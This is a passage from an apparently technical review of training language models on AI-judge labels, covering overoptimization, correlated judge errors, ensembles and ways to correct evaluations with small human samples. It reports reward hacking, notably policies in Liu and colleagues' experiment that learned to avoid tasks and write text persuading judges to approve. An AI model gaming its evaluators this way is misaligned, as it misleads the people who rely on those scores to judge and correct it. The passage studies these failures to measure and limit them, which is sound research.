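to each method's win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. On these curves, the exploring algorithm with a million labels matches offline RLHF with a billion. The offline curve therefore extends 5,000 times beyond its data, and small errors in the exponents matter at that distance. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exploring algorithm's b must be about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. If that ratio were a tenth lower, the projected gain would be about 430.

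The tenfold gain is good evidence about learning from a fixed, complex labeller, because every method had the same labeller and the differences therefore come from the methods. Asghari and colleagues made the labeller much larger than the policy to imitate the complexity of human choices. The size difference also rules out the possibility that the learner succeeded only because it could copy the labeller exactly.

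The gain could be smaller or larger with human raters, because the labeller doesn't reproduce their disagreements and shared errors. The experiment also doesn't show whether people prefer the final policy. In one of the paper's examples, the exploring policy solved an arithmetic problem that the offline policy got wrong, but the paper presents its examples as extreme instances, so they don't show how often this happens.

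The labeller's win rates also guided the choice of settings and, for offline RLHF, determined which saved version of the policy counted as final. The totals of 20,000 and 200,000 labels leave out these judgements, which a team with human raters would have to pay for. Human grading of the final policies would have cost far less than human training labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, 1,000 votes cost $1,300 and 20,000 training labels cost $26,000.

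*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies a similar design to expert feedback. It trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for a human expert whose feedback is scarce. A policy trained directly on Opus's scores represents the best possible performance. Such an experiment can show how many expert judgements a method saves, but not whether a human expert would approve of the plans.

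### A collapse that the labeller can see

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse. The win rate falls when judged by the same model that labelled the training preferences, so that model's differences from human raters aren't needed to explain the collapse. Either the fitted reward model misjudges the policy's new responses, or the policy updates are unstable.

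The fix changes only the policy update. For each pair of responses, the original update pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the fitted probability that the response wins, so the likely winner and the likely loser get equal and opposite pushes. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both pushes. If the likely winner's p is 0.7 and the nudge is 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15 instead of +0.2 and −0.2. Training no longer collapsed with the nudge, while a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse and gave a worse policy.

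Lowering a response's probability frees probability that can go to responses nobody has sampled or labelled. The extra upward nudge may work because it keeps more of that probability on responses the policy already gives.

These win rates would not have shown a collapse that occurred only in human reward. Preventing the visible collapse also lets training run longer, which can move the policy further toward responses that the labeller overrates. The algorithm's KL penalty does little to stop this drift because it keeps the policy near a running average of its own recent weights rather than near the reference policy π_0.

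### Adding a test with known answers

A test that doesn't depend on the labeller can expose some failures without human raters. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small models with online DPO, using the same judge to label preferences and compute win rates, and also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When the judge was DeBERTa-v3-large, a small reward model, policies trained to be harmless often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions. Some of these policies lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy, even though they would have ranked among the best by win rate alone.

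Oh and colleagues also found that active selection of pairs was no better than random selection in most settings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Asghari and colleagues, because the two teams selected pairs differently. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then took the pair with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. A large difference means that the policy already strongly favors one response, so the label may add little information. Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model and chose pairs on which their ensemble disagreed. We therefore can't assume that the tenfold gain applies to active selection in general.

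Active selection helped where training was fragile. With DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma 2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12 points under random selection, with wide variation between runs, but by only 0.4 points under active selection.

### A second model as the grader

Grading with a different model can catch errors that only the labeller makes. But if the grader shares part of an error, its scores may still rise when people are worse off. In the three-response example, the labeller overrates the third response by 3. The next table compares the reference policy with the labeller's optimal policy at η = 0.25, and includes scores from a grader with half the labeller's error.

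| Grader | Score of the third response | Average for π_0 | Average for π_L | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller | 2 | 0.52 | 1.51 | +0.99 |
| A model with half the error | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| People | −1 | 0.49 | −0.04 | −0.53 |

The second grader reports a smaller gain than the labeller, but it still gets the direction wrong.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced a shared error of this kind. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, and its scores were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. Policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first showed the usual overoptimization, while those trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also received high ratings from the gold judge.

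In a gold-model experiment, that would count as success. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and write text that persuaded judges to approve. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. A policy built on the small Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, but it comes from the same company as the gold judge.

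Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For two judges with 92% accuracy, this correlation implies that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

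Across a larger set of frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The small judges were more independent, but they also made many more errors and were right just 66% of the time.

Panels of judges have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

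n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

By this measure, the three frontier judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten open-weight judges is equivalent to about 3.5. In some tests, up to 28% of comparisons looked statistically significant only because the calculation treated every judge's vote as independent.

These correlations come from fixed benchmark pairs. A grader that shares the labeller's errors may be much less accurate on the trained policy's responses.

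The causes of shared errors are uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. The possible causes it lists include similar training data, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data can't separate them.

When answers are either right or wrong, a judge that would make the same mistake as the policy marks that mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from their own provider or family. Judges also understate the accuracy of stronger models, so a policy that surpasses its judge may not be rewarded for the improvement.

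Li and colleagues, who devised the preference leakage score, found that judges were less biased when they were less closely related to the model that wrote the students' training data. The bias was 23.6% when the judge was the same model, 8.9% when it was another model in the same series, and 2.8% when it was from a different series of the same family.

Those students had learned from complete responses. When the judges instead supplied only preference labels for DPO, as they would in online RLHF, the score was 5.2%. That experiment used only one stage of DPO, so it doesn't show how much bias would build up over many rounds.

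### A model labels and people grade

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a large PaLM 2 model label responses from a policy built on the smallest PaLM 2 model. At every step, the policy wrote two responses, the large model judged them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy. Three human raters then compared this online policy with one trained by offline DPO.

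| Task | Raters preferred online | Tie | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

In a four-way comparison on summarization, human raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and standard RLHF 6%. This is direct evidence that training on a model's labels can produce responses that people like better.

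The offline policy, however, had learned from human labels, so the experiment compares a model's labels on fresh responses with people's labels on old ones. Online DPO's advantage could be the net result of a large benefit from fresh responses and a smaller loss from the labelling model's bias. Measuring that loss would take another online run with human labels. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples to change the policy's behaviour visibly, and human labels for that many would cost about $330,000 at $1.30 each.

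Length complicates the human grades too, because the online policy wrote much longer responses and raters often favour longer ones. Guo and colleagues sorted the summaries by length and found that online DPO still scored higher than the other methods at any given length.

The experiment also used Gemini Pro as an automatic grader, to reduce the risk of giving high scores to a policy that had learned to exploit the labeller. On summarization, online DPO had an 82% win rate against offline DPO when Gemini Pro graded the outputs, and 78% when people did, counting each tie as half a win. The model's grades were therefore close to human ratings on this task.

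In a further test, Guo and colleagues told the labeller to prefer responses that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first instruction and 40 with the second, and human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26. All three policies still beat the starting model. A grader with the same instructions as the labeller could have missed the drop in quality and counted the shorter responses as an improvement.

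More recent work also includes human checks, though often small ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four model judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses, and human raters gave it 50.7% wins, 40.6% ties and 8.7% losses. The human win rate was lower because the raters had more ties. When ties are excluded, the trained policy won 85% of the human comparisons and 83% of the model judges' comparisons. The raters were not experts, and the paper treats the test as a diagnostic check.

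Human grading, like any audit of the trained policy's own responses, can miss good responses that training has made rare. Raters also have biases. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an earlier comparison graded by people, reports that policies trained on AI labels and on human labels both wrote longer responses than the starting model, and warns that length may have influenced the human rankings.

### AlpacaFarm compares simulation with people

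AlpacaFarm, from 2023, is still the fullest validation of simulated raters. Dubois and colleagues trained and graded the same methods twice, first with simulated raters and then with crowd workers. The table gives win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The first four methods start from the fine-tuned model in the last row.

| Method | Simulated labels and grades | Human labels and grades |
|---|---|---|
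| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Across all the models in the study, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. That includes models Dubois and colleagues didn't train, such as GPT-4, which won 70% of human comparisons, and the original LLaMA 7B, which won 7%. Almost any grader could rank those two correctly. Among the models they did train, the correlation was 0.94, but there were only six, and two of them used no preference labels. The four preference-based methods came out in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

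The simulation was therefore useful for choosing a method but less reliable for other purposes. Simulated raters preferred ChatGPT to PPO by 15 points, while people slightly preferred PPO. Dubois and colleagues also chose different KL coefficients for PPO, 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the fitted rewards had different scales. Using the simulated setting with human labels would have applied a tenth of the penalty.

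Ranking methods correctly also didn't guarantee a policy that people preferred. Simulated graders scored PPO trained on the simulated pool 10 points above its starting model. When people graded the policies, it won 43% of comparisons, one point less than the starting model. PPO trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

The single GPT-4 prompt was nevertheless worse at reproducing overoptimization than the pool of 13 simulated annotators. When humans provided the labels and grades, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. The pool showed the same pattern when Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of its labels at random. With the GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, so a developer relying on it would optimize for too long.

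Random label flips caused most of this difference. Without them, neither the pool nor GPT-4 showed overoptimization. Of the flip rates tested, 25% was the lowest that produced it. In each of these experiments, the same source labelled the training data and graded the results, so the decline reflects estimation error, not a difference between the simulated raters and people. Noisy labels made the fitted reward model less accurate, and optimization exploited its mistakes.

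A good simulator therefore needs more than high agreement with people. Before the added noise, the pool matched the human majority 65% of the time, almost the same as a held-out person at 66%, and a single prompt reached 68%. To predict when overoptimization begins, a simulator also has to be about as inconsistent as human raters. The human grades of the simulated PPO policy suggest that a simulator can match this inconsistency and still have the wrong preferences.

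Even the human results depend on who the raters were. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 crowd workers who agreed with the researchers' judgements, then dropped one whose agreement with GPT-4 was only about 50%, which makes the human comparison slightly less independent of the simulation. All the instructions were also simple and single-turn, so the close match in rankings may not hold for harder tasks.

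### The minimum to report

*Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post on the newsletter Interconnects, already expressed frustration that public studies of overoptimization relied on simulated reward models. Collecting human labels throughout training is still expensive, but having people check the results at the end can be inexpensive. AlpacaFarm's human grading cost $242 per model for 805 comparisons, with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

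An experiment that makes a claim about human preferences should report at least the following:

1. **Every use of a judge.** Name the model that labelled the data, chose the settings and saved versions, and graded the result. State how these models are related to one another and to the policy. Count the judgements used for tuning separately from the training labels.
2. **How the labeller turned scores into labels.** Say whether it drew picks at random or always chose the higher score, and how much noise the experimenters added.
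3. **Blind human grades of the final policy.** Compare it with the starting policy and the main competing method. Give wins, ties and losses, the number of raters and how often they agreed.
4. **The labeller's agreement with people before and after training.** Use pairs from both the starting and the trained policy. With 400 pairs from each, the margin of error is about five points.
5. **Measures that don't depend on a judge.** Report response length, KL divergence from the reference policy and accuracy on tasks with known answers. Publish a random sample of responses, since reading them exposed the failure that Liu and colleagues found.
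6. **Results with another labeller and a strong baseline.** *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that gains from AI feedback didn't carry over to all models, evaluators and labellers. Some gains may have arisen because the labeller was stronger than the model that wrote the initial training responses. Fine-tuning on responses from the stronger model is therefore a necessary comparison.

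If a model grades most of the responses, the human sample can correct its win rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and the simplest version of this correction takes one line. Suppose that the judge picks the trained policy's response 85% of the time when people prefer it and 40% of the time when they don't. A measured win rate of 60% then implies a human win rate of

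(0.60 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 44%.

The apparent improvement is a decline. The error rates have to come from the trained policy's own responses.

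## What limits the damage

A developer who has some human labels can estimate the bias of a reward model or AI judge and correct for it. Without any human labels, the developer can only limit the damage by optimizing less or by trusting high scores less.

### Optimizing less

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy close to π_0, so a rare response that the stand-in overrates stays rare. In the earlier three-response example, the stand-in gives a rare bad response a reward of 2, while people give it −1. The table shows the average rewards of the policy that is optimal under the stand-in.

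| KL coefficient η | Average stand-in reward | Average human reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | −0.04 |

Human reward peaks at about η = 0.67 and then falls, but the stand-in's reward keeps rising, so a developer can't tell from the stand-in's scores where to stop. Early stopping has the same problem. Having people compare a few saved versions of the policy would roughly locate the peak.

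Caution lowers the average reward when the suspicion is wrong. If people actually valued the third response at 5, like population B in the earlier argument, their average reward would be 1.10 at η = 0.67 and 3.06 at η = 0.25.

Some developers directly penalize a suspected bias, most often a preference for longer answers. This assumes that people don't share the preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People also scored longer summaries higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. It helped on LLMBar, a test where length had no real connection to quality.

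### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

A more selective safeguard lowers the reward only for responses whose reward is uncertain. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic because a response scores well only if the models agree that it is good.

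With best-of-n sampling and 25% of the labels flipped, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Sampling still overoptimized the plain average, but not the two pessimistic rewards. With PPO, the pessimistic rewards prevented overoptimization at a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which eliminated much of the gain. Like other gold-model experiments, these concern only estimation error.

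Results on human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Models of the same size differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point on held-out human preferences. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers in a set of 16 more than half the time.

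That variety made ensembles useful. In a summarization test with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by an ensemble of the largest models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and averaged 85.3% for single models. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of these models' errors.

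No ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers but, far from their training data, can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

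Ensemble members trained on labels from a single reward model or AI judge all learn its bias, as do the reward heads used for exploration. A penalty for disagreement among ensemble members therefore protects only against estimation error. Reducing the bias itself requires labels from different models or judges, and the benefit depends on how similar their errors are.

### How much averaging removes

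Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · [1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k] = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The second term in the last bracket shrinks as the panel grows, but ρ remains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. With that value, the formula gives:

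| Number of judges | Share of one judge's error variance that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 9 | 46% |
| 100 | 40% |

Nine AI judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human annotations each. Their errors were correlated, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

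Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of the items. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Choosing better judges may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

An August 2026 analysis explains why disagreement is a poor warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is specific to the judge. If the parts are independent, then for k judges

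variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k.

The amount of disagreement among judges gives no information about c, because their average can be reliable even when they disagree widely, and they can all be wrong when they agree closely. Nor can c be determined from the scores, since raising the true quality of some responses and lowering every judge's error on them by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. This is the same obstacle as in the earlier argument with two populations, and only outside evidence about quality can remove it.

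The shared error matters more under stronger optimization. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that picking the highest-scoring of K responses loses, on average, at most 2√(2v · log K) in quality compared with picking the best. The term v bounds the spread of the panel's average error, and equals the variance of that average if the errors are normal. With normal errors and Kohli's correlation, the bound is the same for nine judges choosing from 1,000 responses as for one judge choosing from 24.

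Their test on real models was small, with five judges, 120 mathematics problems and 32 candidate answers to each. Averaging all five judges' scores raised the rate of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one judge, and it reduced the overstatement of quality. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. But the panel chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct candidate.

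Measuring the error that all the judges share requires a reference for quality, and noise in that reference looks the same as shared error. Using a single human vote per response as the reference would therefore make the panel look worse than it is. Two references with independent noise avoid this, because the noise cancels out when the errors measured against one are multiplied by the errors measured against the other and the products are averaged.

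### Pessimism against optimism

Pessimism lowers the score of an uncertain response, while the optimism used in exploration raises it. In the earlier example at η = 0.25, an optimistic learner added an uncertainty of 1 to the third response's score of 1 and gave that response 52% of the time. A pessimistic learner subtracts the same amount and gives it 0.04% of the time. In 1,000 pairs drawn from the pessimistic policy, the response would appear less than once on average, so the learner would get almost no data on whether the response deserved the lower score.

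The natural solution is to use one policy to collect labels and another to serve users. The first seeks out uncertain responses and the second avoids those that are still uncertain when training ends. This works well with human labels, which soon show that the third response is bad.

When the stand-in provides the labels, exploration removes the learner's uncertainty about the stand-in's score, and the pessimism penalty disappears with it. The pessimistic policy then gives the bad response about half the time. A pessimistic learner that never explored would have served people better here.

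A penalty can guard against bias in a reward model or AI judge only if labels from that same model don't reduce the penalty. One option is to base the penalty on the number of human labels for similar responses. It would then stay large where only the model has labeled responses, but it would also discourage some good responses there.

### Correcting an evaluation with human labels

A small human sample can correct a large number of a judge's verdicts. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose people and the judge both grade n randomly chosen outputs, and the judge alone grades N more. The estimate of the average human grade is

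judge's average on the N outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the n outputs.

The second term estimates the judge's bias, so the sum is correct on average however biased the judge is. For example, the judge from the earlier win-rate correction picks the trained policy's response 85% of the time when people prefer it and 40% when they don't. On 400 shared comparisons, people might prefer the trained policy's response 44% of the time, while the judge picks it 60% of the time. If the judge picks it in 60.5% of 10,000 further comparisons, subtracting the 16-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 44.5%.

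Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, slightly worse than the 2.5 points from the 400 human votes alone. The judge's verdicts are too loosely related to people's, so subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. A weighted version moves only part of the way from the human average to the corrected estimate. The best weight here is about 0.45, or 45% of the way, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

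Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how far any such method can go. For yes-or-no grades and random samples, no unbiased method that uses only the grades can beat the weighted version. If c is the correlation between the human grades and the judge's, then even unlimited verdicts from the judge multiply the value of the human sample by at most

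1 / (1 − c²).

In the example, c is about 0.46 and the factor is 1.26, so the 400 votes are worth at most about 505.

Their main theorem also assumes that the judge's grades agree with the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model earns a good grade. Under that assumption, c² can't exceed one half, so the factor is at most 2 and the judge saves at most half the human labels.

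For example, suppose a model's answers and a judge's grades are each right 99% of the time. In a favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 2% of the answers, half of them wrongly, so a flag is only limited evidence that an answer is wrong. The factor in this case is about 1.98.

The limit weakens if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could raise the factor to 4. In tests on multiple-choice questions and on GPT-4's verdicts about chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling separately from different groups of questions can help somewhat.

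Comparisons between two policies often fall outside the theorem, because evenly matched policies each win half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula with c still applies. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, c is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 75% gives a factor of 1.33, and a factor of 2 requires about 85%.

All this concerns evaluation, where the aim is to estimate a single number. The theorem doesn't limit how many human labels a judge can save in training, where the aim is to learn a reward for every response. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies training with a small set of human labels and a larger set from an AI judge whose preference probabilities may differ from people's.

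### Choosing comparisons with the bias in mind

Du and colleagues estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation from it together. For each pair of responses, let X be the difference in the features that determine human reward, and W a set of features that describe how the judge deviates. They model the probabilities of choosing the first response as

people: σ(X · θ)

judge: σ(X · θ + W · a).

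The weights θ describe what people want, and a describes the judge's deviation. Human labels depend only on θ, while the judge's labels depend on the sum. Some of the information in the judge's labels therefore goes into estimating a. If A is the total information about θ, D the information about a, and C the overlap between them, the information left about θ when each is a single number is

A − C²/D.

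Suppose X records which response is more detailed and W records which one has bold headings. Near an even split, each label carries 0.25 units of information. A developer buys 20 human labels and 100 judge labels:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Apparent information about detail | Information left after estimating the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The detailed response always has the headings | 30 | 5 |
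| The detailed response has the headings in half the pairs, and the other response has them in the rest | 30 | 30 |

In the first row, the judge's labels can't separate a preference for detail from one for headings, so only the human labels count. In the second row, the effects of the headings balance out, so all the labels count. A rule based only on the apparent information wouldn't distinguish between the two designs.

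The selection method of Du and colleagues maximizes the information that is left and gives more weight to errors in θ that would change the policy more. They tested it on 49,635 Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 15 combinations of human and judge budgets, and 15 random splits of the data. Human budgets ranged from 32 to 512 labels and judge budgets from 256 to 1,024. The matched design in the table uses the same final estimator but selects pairs by their apparent information.

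| Labels used | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human labels and randomly chosen judge labels | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human labels and the matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human labels and the method of Du and colleagues | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Mean regret was 29.1% lower than with the matched design, and regret was lower in 14 of the 15 splits. This test involved no language model training, so regret is for the policy that the fitted reward implies, measured against a reference reward fitted to other human votes. Accuracy on held-out human choices improved by only 0.06 percentage points.

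The budgets also leave out the 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and judges, from which the method learned the features X and W. In theory, one part of the method's error shrinks with the number n of current labels and another with the number m of earlier comparisons. In a simulation with n = 960, the method did worse than the matched design when m was small, about equally well when m was close to n, and better once m was twice n. A developer with few past human labels may therefore do better with the simpler design. The method also can't correct any part of the judge's bias that the features W don't describe.

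### Repairing a reward

Another approach keeps the stand-in's reward and uses human preferences to learn a correction. In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, proposed a method for rewards that people write by hand, such as average speed in a traffic simulation. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is the original reward plus a learned correction.
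2. Collect examples of behaviour from this policy and from a fixed reference policy.
3. Ask for preferences between the two.
4. Refit the correction to all the preferences so far.

The fitting rule favours small corrections. When the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the rule keeps the correction near zero for both examples. When the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the worse example's score rather than raise the better one's. This suits the usual case, in which the policy exploits something the reward overrates. The rule relaxes over time, so the method can still fix rewards that are too low.

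A small sample of human comparisons is enough to expose an error as large as the one in the three-response example at η = 0.25. If people compared 50 pairs, each with one response from the stand-in's optimal policy and one from π_0, about 26 of the pairs would contain the third response and a different one. The stand-in's scores imply that the third response should win about 21 of those, but people would choose it about five times.

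Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T when the reward is linear in known features and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. This matches, up to constants, the bound for an earlier method that learns the reward from scratch, so the theorem doesn't show any benefit from starting with an existing reward. The theorem covers a version of the method that switches to the most uncertain pair of policies when the usual comparison would provide too little information. The version they tested always compares with the reference policy, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

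The tests used four simulated control tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a grid world. They involved no language models, and the preferences came from a known true reward instead of human raters. By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and it needed fewer preferences than learning from scratch. It still worked with a randomly initialized reference policy. On the insulin task, however, performance eventually deteriorated when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repairs.

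### Dividing labels between people and models

Human raters also differ in reliability. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) gives an algorithm that starts from preferences already collected from raters of varying competence, then learns online. Modelling the raters' competence reduced regret considerably in a setting with linear rewards.

A simple model of rater competence multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β for each rater. With a reward difference of 0.5, a rater with β = 0 guesses, one with β = 1 picks the better response 62% of the time, and one with β = 4 picks it 88% of the time. β describes noise but not bias. A judge that always prefers longer answers is very consistent, so it could be assigned a high β for its consistency rather than its skill.

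Routing methods select which comparisons people label and which a model labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a routing method from Miranda and colleagues (2025). HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance. Its experiments covered reward models and best-of-n selection but not policy training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* itself sends selected comparisons to people, has a model label the rest, and trains a policy with DPO on both sets of labels.

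*RLTHF* (2025) first has a language model label all the pairs. It then trains a reward model on those labels, uses the distribution of its scores to find pairs that are probably mislabelled, and has people correct them. The paper reports quality comparable to full human labelling with a fraction of the work. However, if the reward model has learned a consistent bias from the labels, such as favouring longer responses, its scores may not flag the pairs mislabelled because of that bias. Sending people some randomly chosen pairs as well would reduce this risk.

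People and models can also work on the same label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model guided by human annotations and similar examples agreed with verified human labels 93% of the time on one measure and 84% on another, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without language-model tools.

### Spending a fixed human budget

There is little direct evidence on how to spread human labels over a training run, but the mechanisms above suggest where they are most useful. The table shows how many of 100 human comparisons would compare the overrated third response with a different one. The trained policy is the policy that is optimal under the stand-in.

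| Source of the two responses | η = 0.25 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from π_0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both from the trained policy | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| One from each | 52 | 99 |

Labels collected before training would mostly miss the error. Labels on pairs drawn only from the trained policy work at η = 0.25, but at η = 0.1 nearly every pair consists of the third response twice. Comparing responses from the current policy with responses from π_0 works at both values of η.

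An audit of one policy is also weak evidence about later ones. By Pinsker's inequality, if the current policy has a KL divergence of K from the audited one, the share of any type of response may have changed by up to √(K/2). That is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02, and at K = 2 the inequality allows any change. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, policies reached a KL divergence of 50 or more from their starting point. Similarly, Dorner and colleagues point out that in evaluation, a judge's bias can differ so much between models that developers have to estimate it again for each one.

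It therefore makes sense to schedule human labels by how far the policy has moved, not by training time. Disagreement between reward models can help decide when to collect them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less about how to rank responses as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. A sudden drop in agreement is a good reason to collect labels early. Scheduled labels are still worth collecting when agreement is stable, because the models may be making the same errors.

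With 2,000 comparisons, which would cost about $2,600 at the price that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, a reasonable plan would be:

- **200 before training**, on random pairs from π_0, to catch common biases such as length.
- **1,200 during training**, in several batches, mostly comparing the current policy with π_0. Part of each batch should be random, because pairs chosen for being suspicious can't give a fair estimate of the stand-in's overall agreement with people.
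- **200 on responses that training has made much rarer**, to find good ones that the stand-in underrates.
- **400 for the final evaluation**, which the developer never uses for training or for choosing settings.

These proportions are a judgement, not the result of an optimization. A developer with a trusted stand-in could use a smaller share during training, and one using a small η should use a larger share. The final 400 are the hardest to replace with a model. Alone, they give a margin of error of about five percentage points on the win rate, and adding 10,000 verdicts from the judge in the evaluation example would reduce it only to about 4.4 points.
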